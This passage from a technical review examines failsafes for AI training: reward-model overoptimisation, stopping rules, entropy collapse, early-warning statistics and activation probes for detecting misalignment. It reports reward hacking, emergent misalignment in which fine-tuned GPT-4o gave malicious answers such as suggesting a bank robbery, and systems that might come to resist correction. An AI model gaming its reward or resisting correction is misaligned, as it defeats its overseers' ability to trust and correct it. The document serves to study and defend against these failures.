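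Larger proxies and more training comparisons led to higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies predicted the gold model's choices barely better than chance. Making the optimised model larger hardly changed the KL divergence at which the gold score peaked. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the initial model, measured by KL divergence, than best-of-$n$ sampling did for a similar improvement, so a safe distance for one method can't serve as the limit for the other. Many developers add a penalty for moving away from the initial model. In these experiments the penalty worked like early stopping, because the gold score at a given distance was the same with or without it, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings.

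The formulas also apply to systems without an explicit proxy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on preference comparisons, with no separate reward model. When GPT-4's judgments were used as the ground truth, the reinforcement-learning formula fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic alternative.

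Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall without something else, such as the rare but huge mistakes of the grader above. Gao and colleagues prove that if the true value and the proxy's error are independent and both follow bell curves, the true value always rises with the proxy, only more slowly. If the two have equal variance, each point of proxy score brings half a point of true value. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) draws on recent theorems to distinguish three cases by how common extreme values are (the thickness of the tails). If extreme true values are more common than extreme errors, optimisation remains useful ("benign" Goodhart). As extreme errors become relatively more common, optimisation first becomes useless ("weak") and then harmful ("strong"). Mathematicians have proved this only for particular families of distributions.

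### What it costs to miss the peak

The peak is where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-$n$ sampling the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, and for reinforcement learning it is $\alpha - \beta - \beta \ln d$. Setting each to zero gives

$$d^*_{\text{best-of-}n} = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad d^*_{\text{RL}} = \exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha}{\beta} - 1\right).$$

The exponential makes the peak in reinforcement learning much harder to stop at. Suppose a developer knows $\alpha$ but must estimate $\beta$, and stops at the estimated peak. The numbers below are invented for illustration and use $\alpha = 1$, with $\beta = 0.1$ for best-of-$n$ sampling and $\beta = 0.3$ for reinforcement learning.

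| Estimate of $\beta$ | Best-of-$n$: stops at $d$ | Share of peak value | RL: stops at $d$ | Share of peak value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% too low | 6.25 | 94% | 23.7 | 38% |
| Correct | 5.00 | 100% | 10.3 | 100% |
| 20% too high | 4.17 | 97% | 5.9 | 89% |

Underestimating $\beta$ by 20 per cent loses about 6 per cent of the peak value in best-of-$n$ sampling and about 62 per cent in reinforcement learning. The best-of-$n$ loss is the same for any $\alpha$ and $\beta$, but the reinforcement learning loss varies because the developer overshoots the peak by a factor of $e^{0.25\alpha/\beta}$. The same percentage error loses 18 per cent of the peak value when $\beta = 0.5$ and all of the gain when $\beta = 0.25$. When $\beta$ is smaller still, the model ends up worse than it began. In reinforcement learning, a better proxy therefore has a more distant peak, and a given percentage error in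 $\beta$ loses a larger share of the peak value.

Overshooting is also easier in reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found that KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ grows roughly in proportion to the steps. In the example, stopping at 23.7 instead of 10.3 means training for a little over twice as long, which could easily happen by accident. In best-of-$n$ sampling, extra distance becomes expensive very quickly. If the peak is at $d = 2$, which takes about 150 answers, overshooting it by 25 per cent takes about 1,400. (With $\beta = 0.1$, reaching the peak at all would take some 200 billion answers to each question, so nobody would pass it by mistake.)

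In both methods, an error in $\beta$ that makes the system stop too late is worse than an equal error that makes it stop too early. If the formulas hold, a developer who is unsure of $\beta$ should assume a value on the high side.

### Stopping without seeing the true value

Gao and colleagues could find the peak because they had the gold score. A real system has no gold score, so its failsafe needs another way to decide when to stop. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a rule that provably stops optimization before the true reward starts to fall, if the developer can set an upper limit on how wrong the proxy might be.

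They worked with small simulated worlds, such as grids and trees, in which an agent moves between a limited number of states. They described an agent's behaviour as a list of how often it takes each action in each state, with later actions counting for less. Each list is a point in a space, and each reward function is a direction in that space. The angle between two directions measures how much the two reward functions disagree. At an angle of zero, they rank all possible behaviours identically.

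The set of possible behaviours forms a shape with flat faces. Training starts the agent inside this shape and moves it in the direction of the proxy reward. As long as that direction is less than 90 degrees from the direction of the true reward, the true reward rises too. Eventually the agent reaches a face and can only increase the proxy reward further by moving along it, which may lower the true reward. Each new face turns the path further from the proxy's direction, so the risk of lowering the true reward grows as training continues.

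Let $\varphi$ be the angle between the agent's current path and the proxy's direction, and suppose that the true reward lies within an angle $\theta$ of the proxy. In the worst case, the angle between the path and the true reward is $\varphi + \theta$. Once that exceeds 90 degrees, the true reward may be falling. This is the same as $\cos\varphi < \sin\theta$. The developer can observe $\cos\varphi$, because it is the proxy reward gained per unit of distance, as a fraction of the most that any direction could give. The rule is therefore to stop when

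$$\frac{\text{gain in proxy reward}}{\text{distance moved}} < \sin\theta \times \text{largest possible gain per unit of distance}.$$

With a bound of 10 degrees on the angle, training stops when the rate of gain falls below 17 per cent of the maximum. The threshold rises to 50 per cent with a bound of 30 degrees and 87 per cent with 60 degrees. A developer who knows only that the angle is no more than 90 degrees must stop at once, since the true reward might fall with the first step. The rule cannot work without a bound, because the proxy's progress shows which way the agent is moving but not how that movement affects the true reward.

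If the bound is correct, the true reward never falls during training. If each step also brings a smaller gain per unit of distance than the one before, no other stopping point in the run has a better worst case. If the bound is too small, the guarantee no longer holds, and the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule.

In experiments by Karwowski and colleagues, the true reward fell in 19.3 per cent of runs without the rule. That figure depends on how the team generated the worlds and rewards, so it doesn't estimate how often real systems over-optimise. With the rule and a correct bound, the true reward never fell. But the rule stops optimisation as soon as any true reward the bound allows might fall, even if most would still rise. On average, this lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the environment. The rule also requires the developer to calculate how often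 the agent takes each action in each state, which in a large system can only be approximated, and takes some computation. The team suggests estimating $\theta$ from the data used to train the proxy, or from a sample of expert judgements.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit from the amount of training data instead. Let $M$ be the number of comparisons that the proxy has learned from and $K$ the KL divergence that the developer allows. Their model treats the true values of answers as independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and assumes that a fraction $p$ of all possible answers is relevant to any one question. The average gain in true value is then at most

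$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

When $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise this ceiling, because the comparisons do not contain enough information to identify better answers. If $M$ is 300,000, the useful limit on $K$ is about 8.7 nats when $p$ is 1 per cent and about 4.1 nats when $p$ is 0.01 per cent. Doubling the data adds at most 0.7 nats. We can calculate this limit without knowing the true reward, but $p$ is a simplification that nobody has measured for a real system. The theorem also doesn't determine whether the true value levels off or falls beyond the limit, since that depends on the proxy.

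To test the theory, the team repeated the gold-reward design with newer models, including a gold model with 70 billion parameters. The highest gold score grew roughly with the square root of $\ln M$, as predicted, though for the smallest proxy a formula using $\ln M$ itself fit almost as well. The team located each peak by looking at the gold score. They confirmed how the peak's height depends on data, but did not test whether a developer could use the formula to stop in time.

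Another option is to measure the true value from time to time, even imperfectly. *EvalStop* (2026) does this for platforms that run many training jobs at once, using scores from separate evaluations to decide which jobs to stop. Of the jobs it stopped, 98.3 per cent were over-optimising, and it stopped only 1.5 per cent of the healthy ones. By comparison, a rule that waited for the training loss to level off caught only 38.3 per cent of the over-optimising jobs and stopped 24.7 per cent of the healthy ones, because the loss levels off at a similar stage in both. Stopping every job at a fixed point saved the most computing time but cut short 64.5 per cent of the healthy jobs. (A later section discusses the consequences of such false alarms.) But the evaluations have to stay independent, because they become another proxy if developers train models to do well on them.

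Maier and colleagues doubt that any method can predict when pursuing an imperfect objective will start to do harm in general-purpose AI. Nobody can write down such a system's true goal mathematically, so nobody can know how common extreme errors are. They consider the strong, harmful form of Goodhart's law a plausible default and conclude that developers need to limit optimisation itself, for example by stopping early with a safety margin.

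Their premise is convincing, but it rules out less than it may seem to. Karwowski and colleagues don't need the true goal, only a limit, $\theta$, on how far the proxy can be from it. Developers also don't always need to find the peak in advance, because they can return to a saved version once independent evaluations show a decline. They need to know it in advance only when overshooting has irreversible effects, such as when the system acts in the world while it learns or becomes able to resist correction. A safety margin makes sense in those cases, but nobody yet has a well-founded value of $\theta$ for calculating one for a general-purpose system. Signs of reward hacking in a model's internal activations, which a later section examines, might give a warning without needing $\theta$.

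### When a model runs out of alternatives

Optimisation can also stall when the reward is accurate. Developers train reasoning models on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and reward each correct solution. The model becomes more likely to use approaches that already work, so its entropy falls and it tries fewer alternatives. If its entropy falls close to zero before it finds better approaches, it has little left to learn from.

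Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, fitted a formula that links entropy $H$, in nats, to performance $R$:

$$R = -a e^{H} + b.$$

Performance peaks at $b - a$, when entropy reaches zero. At entropy $H$, the gain still available is $a(e^H - 1)$, so entropy shows how much performance can still improve. For example, if $a$ is 0.2 and $b$ is 0.8, performance is 47 per cent when entropy is 0.5 nats and can't exceed 60 per cent.

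Across eleven models, Cui and colleagues found that entropy fell by 73 per cent in the first 200 training steps, about a twelfth of the total. The models made 76 per cent of their eventual performance gain in the same period. A curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted performance over the next 200 with an error of about 1 per cent, so it can forecast a stall long before it happens.

The ceiling can change with the training method. Entropy falls when answers that were already likely turn out better than average, and rises when an unlikely answer succeeds. Cui's team therefore designed two methods that limit the updates that reduce entropy most. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a guide to using them with an open-source training library, reports that one of them kept entropy more than ten times higher than ordinary training did. It also raised the average score of a 32-billion-parameter model on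 seven mathematics tests from 45.8 to 52.2. With $a$ and $b$ fixed, the formula implies that a model with more entropy left should score lower. This one scored higher, so the new method must have changed the curve. The forecast applies to a particular training method, and developers who expect a stall can switch to another.

*On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) reports a similar pattern. In ordinary training, entropy was largely gone after about 175 steps, and test scores levelled off around the same time. A run with controlled entropy kept improving.

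Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, tested a control that resembles a small failsafe. They measured a model's entropy before training and used that level as a threshold. Whenever entropy fell below it, the training program added a reward for variety, then removed the reward once entropy recovered. Accuracy on a mathematics competition kept rising and overtook that of a model trained without this control, so a model can improve without using up its entropy.

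The same experiments show that entropy is a poor guide to performance in general. As a model trained only on mathematics lost entropy, its coding scores tended to rise (a rank correlation of −0.89 between entropy and score) and its scores for following instructions tended to fall (+0.63). Its scores on one mathematics test had almost no relationship with entropy (+0.05). A monitor that tracked only entropy would therefore have needed opposite rules depending on which ability mattered.

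In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) rewarded models by the equivalent of a coin toss, so there was nothing to learn from the rewards. Entropy still fell, because a standard limit on the size of each update favours answers that are already likely. They conclude that lower entropy doesn't by itself improve performance.

Too much entropy is also a problem. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) describes "entropy explosion", in which a model's choices become so random that noise drowns out the learning signal. One popular remedy for entropy collapse prevented the collapse but not a later stall. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's log, records one version of a search agent that stopped exploring as its entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps, and another run in which entropy exploded. A failsafe based on entropy therefore needs both an upper and a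 lower threshold, and should check them against scores on separate test problems.

A collapse can also become self-sustaining. A common training method, GRPO, has the model attempt each problem several times and rewards each attempt relative to the group's average. If every attempt fails, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the group. Aphale and Liu show in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* that the variance of the rewards within a group is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is now the chance that an attempt succeeds. If $p$ is 2 per cent and each group has eight attempts, all eight fail 85 per cent of the time, so most of the training has no effect.

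They found that developers can cause this before reinforcement learning begins, by training a model for too long on worked examples. In one of the two models they tested, longer training on examples lowered the best result after reinforcement learning from 81 per cent of problems solved within ten attempts to 48 per cent. The versions that scored highest before reinforcement learning tended to do worst after it. A developer who chose the highest-scoring version, as is usual, would have picked a poor starting point, because the score was only a proxy for the ability to go on learning. The developer could still return to an earlier saved version, but more reinforcement learning on the chosen one would achieve little.

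## Do general statistical warning signs appear before a collapse?

Each limit described so far needs its own sensor, such as a record of outside data or an independent test score. A general warning sign would be more convenient because it would work without anyone knowing where the limit is. Ecosystem and climate researchers have looked for such signs for years. Their best candidate appears before collapses in which a system gradually loses stability, but it is of little use before other kinds. It is not yet known whether this sign appears before failures in AI training.

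### Critical slowing down

Suppose a system has a resting state, and let $x_t$ be its displacement from that state at step $t$. At each step the system keeps a fraction $\lambda$ of its displacement and receives a new random disturbance $\varepsilon_t$ with variance 1:

$$x_{t+1} = \lambda x_t + \varepsilon_t.$$

When $\lambda$ is 0.5, half of any displacement disappears in one step. When $\lambda$ is 0.99, halving it takes 69 steps, and when $\lambda$ reaches 1, the system no longer recovers. At many tipping points, the forces that pull a system back to rest gradually weaken until they vanish, so $\lambda$ rises towards 1 and recovery gets slower and slower, which is called critical slowing down.

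The slowdown also shows in the system's ordinary fluctuations, so it can be seen without pushing the system. The correlation between each reading and the next (the lag-1 autocorrelation) equals $\lambda$. The variance $v$ settles when each step adds as much variance as it removes, so $v = \lambda^2 v + 1$, which gives $v = 1/(1-\lambda^2)$.

| $\lambda$ | Steps to halve a disturbance | Autocorrelation | Variance |
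|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 0.9 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 0.99 | 50 |

*Early-Warning Signals for Critical Transitions* (Scheffer and colleagues, 2009) presented signs like these as a possible general warning for systems as different as ecosystems and financial markets. *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point Leading to Population Collapse* (Dai and colleagues, 2012) tested the idea on laboratory yeast. Fluctuations in population density grew larger and lasted longer near the tipping point, as the theory predicts. *TokaMind for Power Grid* (2026) mentions later uses in climate science and epilepsy research, but uses the signs more cautiously, to decide when to trust a classifier's output.

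Detecting these warning signs takes time because it requires many readings. With 100 readings, an estimate of the autocorrelation has a standard error of about 0.04 if the true value is 0.9 and about 0.03 if it is 0.95. The standard error of the difference between two such estimates is then about 0.05, as large as the difference itself, so a monitor could not reliably distinguish the two values. With 1,000 readings, the difference is about three times its standard error. The readings have to be taken as the system approaches the tipping point, and the time spent collecting them counts towards $r$, the time the failsafe takes to recognise a signal.

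Variance is also easy to misread. It rises about fourfold when $\lambda$ goes from 0.5 to 0.9, but also when $\lambda$ stays the same and the disturbances double in size. In this simple process, autocorrelation does not depend on the size of the disturbances, so a monitor should track both variance and autocorrelation.

### When the signs fail

The theory assumes that a system loses its stability slowly and that disturbances stay small. A large enough disturbance can tip a system that is as stable as it ever was. The standard example is a particle in one of two valleys, jostled by random noise until it happens to cross the ridge between them. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, a review that applies this branch of mathematics to AI, gives a formula for the average wait. For its example landscape, with a ridge 0.25 high and noise of intensity $D$, the wait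 is about

$$\tau \approx 4.44\,e^{0.25/D}.$$

With $D = 0.05$ this is about 660 units of time, and with half as much noise it is about 98,000. The landscape never changes, so recovery times show no trend. The wait is also close to memoryless, so a particle that has already spent 600 units in the valley will still stay for another 660 on average. Ditlevsen and Johnsen (2010) concluded from an ice-core record that the abrupt warmings of the last ice age were probably of this kind and therefore hard to predict.

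A system can also collapse because conditions change too fast. Consider

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = (x+s)^2 - 1,$$

where $s$ is a setting that someone can change. For any fixed $s$ there is a stable resting level at $x = -s-1$, and the system recovers from small disturbances equally quickly whatever $s$ is. Now suppose $s$ rises at a steady speed $r_s$, so that the resting level keeps moving. Writing $y = x + s$ turns the equation into $dy/dt = y^2 - 1 + r_s$, which has a resting level only if $r_s$ is at most 1. At a speed of 0.9 the system lags behind but keeps up. At 1.1 it runs away in about nine units of time, even though every setting along the way would have been safe if the change had stopped there. Ashwin and colleagues (2012) describe this as rate-dependent tipping. Tests of recovery at fixed settings would find nothing wrong.

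Researchers often look for the signs in systems already known to have collapsed, which is a problem for some of the historical evidence. Take the process above with $\lambda$ fixed at 0.9, and suppose the system fails if $x$ ever reaches 9, about four times its usual spread. Any failure is then pure chance. But if $x$ is 9 now, it was on average about 3.1 ten steps ago and 1.1 twenty steps ago, since only a run of disturbances in one direction could have carried it so far. The record of a failed system therefore climbs steadily away from rest just before the failure, which looks a lot like slow recovery and growing variance.

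In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) simulated systems that collapsed by chance and found that common warning statistics gave too many false positives. To avoid this, researchers need to follow systems from the beginning and include those that survive. Experiments with replicate populations, such as the one on yeast, make this possible.

### Flickering

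When disturbances are large, a system near a tipping point may switch back and forth between its old state and a new one before settling in the new one. This is called flickering. It can appear when the system never stays in one state long enough for anyone to measure a slow recovery.

Babazadeh Maghsoodlo, Anand and Bauch (2025), in *Echoes Before Collapse*, trained neural networks to recognise flickering, using 4,000 simulated series, half of which contained it. They then tested the detector on six simulated systems it had not seen, with 300 runs of each under two conditions. In one condition, the system approached a tipping point and flickered. In the other, it stayed where it was while the noise rose and fell again, so the variance rose in both conditions.

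They scored each method by the chance that it would rank a randomly chosen flickering run above a randomly chosen run without flickering. A rule based on variance scored about 0.5 in most of the six systems, which is chance level. The detector did much better in all of them. This confirms the weakness of variance described above, although the team chose the comparison to be as hard for variance as possible.

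On real data, the detector found flickering in the body temperatures of two dormice before hibernation and in a sediment record from Ethiopia that covers the end of a wet period in North Africa several thousand years ago. It missed flickering in two other dormice, and the team suspect this was because the spacing of their temperature spikes was unlike anything in the training data. All five records ended in a transition, so they can't be used to estimate how often the detector would raise a false alarm on real data, which is the selection problem that Boettiger and Hastings described.

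Flickering also cannot trigger a failsafe if the system's first visit to the new state is irreversible, because flickering requires the system to come back.

### A collapse that is said to give no warning

Truong and Truong (2025) go further in *Entropy Collapse*, claiming that many intelligent systems collapse without any of these signs. The paper is a preprint from the company Clevix and was revised in March 2026. If they are right, a failsafe that monitors for slow recovery would be useless against an important kind of failure that includes model collapse.

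They study a system with $N$ possible outputs, where $P_t(i)$ is the probability of output $i$ at step $t$. Each step changes the probabilities by the rule

$$P_{t+1}(i) = (1-\beta)\,\frac{P_t(i)^{\alpha}}{\sum_j P_t(j)^{\alpha}} + \frac{\beta}{N}.$$

When $\alpha$ is above 1, the rule favours outputs that are already common. For example, with $\alpha = 2$ and no novelty, probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent become 69 and 31 per cent. $\beta$ is the share of novelty, which the rule spreads evenly over all outputs. For a model trained repeatedly on its own output, Truong and Truong take $\beta$ to be the share of outside data and $\alpha$ to be $1/T$, where $T$ is the sampling temperature (higher temperatures make the model's choices more random). This is a simplification, because real outside data would not be spread evenly over all outputs.

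They show that the state in which all outputs are equally likely is stable only while

$$\alpha < \alpha_c = \frac{1}{1-\beta}.$$

With 50 outputs and $\beta = 0.003$, the threshold for $\alpha$ is 1.003. Just above it, one output ends up with 82 per cent of the probability, and entropy drops from 3.91 to 1.18 nats. Because this drop is abrupt, the paper concludes that developers cannot use recovery times or variance as early warnings and can only keep $\alpha$ below the threshold.

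The paper's own mathematics contradicts this. If one output starts with slightly more than its equal share, each step multiplies the excess by $(1-\beta)\alpha$. This factor is the $\lambda$ of the simple process above, and the threshold is where it reaches 1. With $\beta = 0.003$, a small disturbance halves in about 6 steps when $\alpha$ is 0.9, 53 steps when it is 0.99 and about 690 steps when it is 1.002, which is critical slowing down. Truong and Truong correctly point out that recovery times stay finite up to the threshold, but they grow without limit as $\alpha$ approaches it.

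The mistake is to infer how the system behaves before collapse from where it ends up. According to the paper itself, the signs work for ecosystems that tip when a stable state and an unstable one merge and disappear. Those ecosystems also jump to a distant new state. The signs depend on the old state losing its stability gradually, which it does here. This is consistent with the paper's result that, just above the threshold, the time to collapse is proportional to $1/(\alpha - \alpha_c)$, so the system becomes extremely slow on that side too.

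The claim is more reasonable for entropy itself. If one of the 50 outputs rises from 2 to 2.2 per cent, entropy falls by only about 0.0001 nats out of 3.91. A monitor that recorded only entropy could easily miss such changes, but recording the individual probabilities could show how slowly they return to normal.

A warning might still come too late if a shock could tip the system well below the threshold. For that, the collapsed state must already be stable while the even one still is. Solving the rule for its fixed points with 50 outputs shows how wide this range is:

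| $\beta$ | Both states stable for $\alpha$ between | $\lambda$ at the start of the range | Steps to halve a small disturbance there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 1.0013 and 1.0030 | 0.998 | 410 |
| 0.01 | 1.0044 and 1.0101 | 0.994 | 123 |
| 0.05 | 1.023 and 1.053 | 0.972 | 24 |
| 0.1 | 1.047 and 1.111 | 0.942 | 12 |

At $\beta = 0.003$, the setting behind the paper's main figures, the range is less than 0.2 per cent wide. By the time a shock could cause a lasting collapse, recovery is already hundreds of times slower than in a system that halves its disturbances every step. With more novelty the range is wider, and a shock could tip the system after a much milder slowdown. At $\alpha = 1.002$ and $\beta = 0.003$, for instance, an output that rises from 2 per cent to a little over 5 per cent will go on to take about 69 per cent. (This also disproves a remark in the paper that the even state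 is the only stable one below the threshold. The remark is incompatible with the paper's claim, which is correct, that there is a range where both are stable.)

The same calculation weakens the claim that the collapse is irreversible. Once $\alpha$ falls below the range in the table, the collapsed state disappears and the system drifts back to the even state. At $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.003$, each step removes 0.3 per cent of the remaining imbalance, so undoing nine tenths of it takes about 770 steps. The system can therefore recover, though slowly, provided that the even state is the one developers want back.

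Truong and Truong also trained a very small language model, with two layers and a vocabulary of 50, on its own output. They tried 92 combinations of temperature and outside data, with eight runs of each. The model collapsed abruptly, and the drop of 2.92 nats was close to the predicted minimum of 2.73. But the threshold was about 15 per cent higher than predicted. They attribute this to the model's small size and fit a correction with a constant of 7.5, although they say to expect a value of around one. They checked the speed of collapse using four points, leaving out a point nearer the threshold because it was too noisy, and points further away where collapse took up to four times as long as predicted. Testing the no-warning claim would require measuring how quickly the model recovers from small disturbances below the threshold, and they report no such measurement.

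The model does allow a different kind of collapse without warning, in which a system starts beyond its threshold. It never approaches the threshold, so critical slowing down cannot appear. Truong and Truong estimate that well-known experiments on model collapse began with settings 6 to 36 per cent above the threshold. In such cases the warning would have to come from the settings, which the developers know before training begins.

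### Warning signs in neural-network training

Farid lists as an open problem whether autocorrelation and variance rise before abrupt changes in training, such as loss spikes (sudden jumps in a model's error). One difficulty is that healthy training can run at the edge of stability. When training uses all the data at every step, each step multiplies a displacement by $1 - \eta h$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate (the size of the step) and $h$ is the curvature of the error in that direction. Training is stable if $\eta h$ is below 2. In experiments with neural networks, $\eta h$ tends to climb to about 2 and stay there while the model keeps improving. In a small language model that Farid trained, $\eta h$ exceeded this limit by 5 to 14 per cent in several directions without any breakdown.

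A monitor that tripped whenever a system neared instability would therefore trip during normal training. It might also test for the wrong signal, since at this edge $\lambda$ approaches −1 instead of 1. Displacements then change sign at each step. Variance still rises, but the autocorrelation falls towards −1.

"Critical" can even describe a healthy network. *Critical dynamics governs deep learning* (Vock and Meisel, 2025) uses the word for a balance in which signals neither die out nor explode as they pass through a network's layers. Among 80 image-recognition models, those closer to this balance tended to be more accurate. The paper attributes both model collapse and the decline of models that learn one task after another to a loss of this balance. This explanation covers failures that had already happened, and an alarm based on it would have to detect movement away from a critical point.

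In *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) deliberately disturbed training to look for warning signs. In one test, a single spike in the learning rate permanently ruined training with one common reinforcement-learning method, while two others with similar earlier scores stayed stable. The team then combined many measurements of each run into one summary. In runs that collapsed, this summary moved away from its normal range beforehand. No single measurement was as reliable, which is evidence against using a failsafe with only one sensor.

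They state that they established this order by looking back from the collapse and did not forecast it. The summary also uses performance measures, so it is not fully independent of the decline it is supposed to precede. Because the team caused the disturbances, the results provide little evidence of how much warning a spontaneous failure would give.

The longest lead times come from a change that developers usually welcome. Grokking is a late, sudden jump in a model's performance on new examples, long after it has mastered the training examples. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) reports a signal that came first in 11 of 13 runs on one task. The signal left between 53 and 97 per cent of the time to grokking as warning. But 12 of the 13 runs grokked, so there was only one in which a false alarm was possible. The paper also fits a formula for the lead time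 $\Delta t$ in terms of the step $t$ at which grokking occurs:

$$\Delta t = 0.149\,t^{1.18}.$$

For the slowest runs, with $t$ around 115,000, the formula gives a lead time of about 140,000 steps, which would put the signal before the start of training. The signal may well be real, but the formula can't be used to work out when the jump happens.

In *The Kinetics of Training*, Dong (2026) proposes a reason why the timing of some of these transitions is hard to predict. The paper compares a new ability to a crystal, which can only grow after enough molecules happen to line up. Several parts of a network may have to align at once, and having all but one in place brings almost no benefit. In the small test tasks where the ability was hardest to form, the waiting time was close to memoryless. If the average wait is 1,000 steps, a run that has already waited 5,000 still has about 1,000 to go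 on average, and the training curve doesn't show when the transition will come. In easy tasks, the waiting time was nearly the same in every run.

Even so, the timing was sometimes predictable. Dong, an independent researcher, studied the ability to continue a repeated sequence, which depends on a simpler component that forms earlier in training. In five models, the ability appeared after about 1.24 times as many training steps as the component. Dong then kept this ratio fixed and used it to predict when the ability would appear in six other models, with a median error of 5 per cent. This is a real forecast, but of a gain in ability rather than a collapse. It also comes fairly late, because it can't be made until the component forms, about four fifths of the way to the ability's appearance.

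The same work describes a failure that the usual monitors would miss. When Dong withheld the data needed for the ability, models gradually lost the capacity to learn it. With the data available from the start, they learned it in about 506 steps. After 600 steps on other text, they needed about 1,108, and after 3,600, they still had not learned it within another 4,400. The error on held-out text fell smoothly throughout. Resetting one part of the attention weights (which determine what the model looks at in its input) restored the capacity in six runs out of six, so what had looked like a point of no return was reversible. Dong found the deadline by trying different delays and did not forecast it from a signal.

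A small model also showed something like flickering as the share of useful data fell to about 0.5 per cent. Some runs acquired the ability early, others took more than ten times as long, and in one run the ability formed and then disappeared. Near that level, an ability that appears briefly could be a sign that the model is about to lose it, though nobody has tested this as an alarm.

A trained model can also collapse on a smaller scale while it writes, when it gets stuck repeating the same words. In most of the loops Farid studied, each repetition made escape harder until the difficulty levelled off after three or four, so the time to act is short. Acting once a loop has formed does not help much. When Farid raised the temperature as soon as a loop was detected, the share of texts that ended in a loop fell from 68 to 6 per cent, but 94 per cent were still repetitive, because the repeated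 words remained in the text the model was continuing.

*Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) tested whether detectors that read a model's internal activity could spot a loop before it began. On one model, they caught 99 per cent of the failures, but mostly after the loop had begun. On two others, they usually gave a warning beforehand.

*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of forecasting. It gave 11 language models and a range of statistical methods the first fifth of each of 682 real training runs, along with the run's settings, description and code. On smooth error curves, the best language model's forecast errors were about a third as large as those from repeating the last value, and slightly smaller than those of the best curve-fitting method. On the noisy reward curves of reinforcement learning, they were a little over half as large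 as those from repeating the last value, and much smaller than those of curve fitting. But no method could reliably predict which runs would fail.

This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to predict failure from ordinary training logs, which may not contain the signs. *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a collapse in the training loss as the late result of a fault that may have gone undetected for some time. For many of the runs, Zhao and colleagues also gave forecasters ten averages instead of the raw readings, which removes most of the step-to-step fluctuations that critical slowing down would affect. The runs collected from the public were already sparsely logged, and one had only twelve readings in its first fifth. With so few readings, an estimated autocorrelation of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.25, so the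 log could not have revealed critical slowing down even if it was there.

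## What has been seen inside trained models before they went wrong?

Ordinary training logs give little warning of which runs will fail, so researchers have also looked for signals in the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Some of these signals accurately identify a misbehaving model. There is much less evidence that they appear before the misbehaviour, and in the most direct test of timing, the two typically appeared at the same time.

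### How to read an internal signal

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of numbers called activations. The list is also a point in a space with one dimension per number, and many concepts correspond roughly to directions in that space.

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, worked with models whose lists had about 4,000 numbers. They looked for the directions of seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. For each trait they wrote five instructions that fit it and five that contradict it, and put the same 30 questions to the model under every instruction. If $\bar{h}^+$ and $\bar{h}^-$ are the average activations under the two sets of instructions, the trait's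 direction is

$$d = \frac{\bar{h}^+ - \bar{h}^-}{\lVert \bar{h}^+ - \bar{h}^- \rVert}.$$

The reading for any later activation $h$ is the dot product $h \cdot d$, which measures how far $h$ lies along that direction.

Suppose a layer had only two numbers per token, and they averaged (3, 1) under safe instructions and (0, 5) under unsafe ones. The difference is (3, −4), which has length 5, so the direction for harmlessness is (0.6, −0.8). If the model's average on neutral questions is (2, 2) before further training, its reading along this direction is −0.4. If the average is (1, 4) afterwards, the reading is −2.6. We can therefore tell that the model has moved 2.2 units away from harmlessness without reading its answers.

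A linear probe turns such a reading into a probability. It learns a weight for each number and a constant $b$ from labelled examples, then computes

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}.$$

With weights of (−0.6, 0.8) and a constant of −1, the probe gives a 35 per cent probability of harm before the training and 83 per cent after it. A failsafe with a threshold of 50 per cent would trip only after the training.

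A probe learns whatever separates its examples, which might be the tone or length of the text instead of the harm. Steering is a stronger test, in which researchers add a multiple of the direction to the model's activations while it writes and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, specialised set of examples. In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. Other narrow data can also cause it. One version of GPT-4o, fine-tuned on incorrect advice about car maintenance, suggested a bank robbery when asked for quick ways to make money.

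In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for what changes inside the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features, drawn here from a set of 2.1 million, each with its own direction. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after fine-tuning on bad data and steered GPT-4o with each. The feature with the strongest effect, which they named the "toxic persona", normally responds to the speech of morally dubious characters. Steering towards it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and steering away from it suppressed misbehaviour in the fine-tuned versions.

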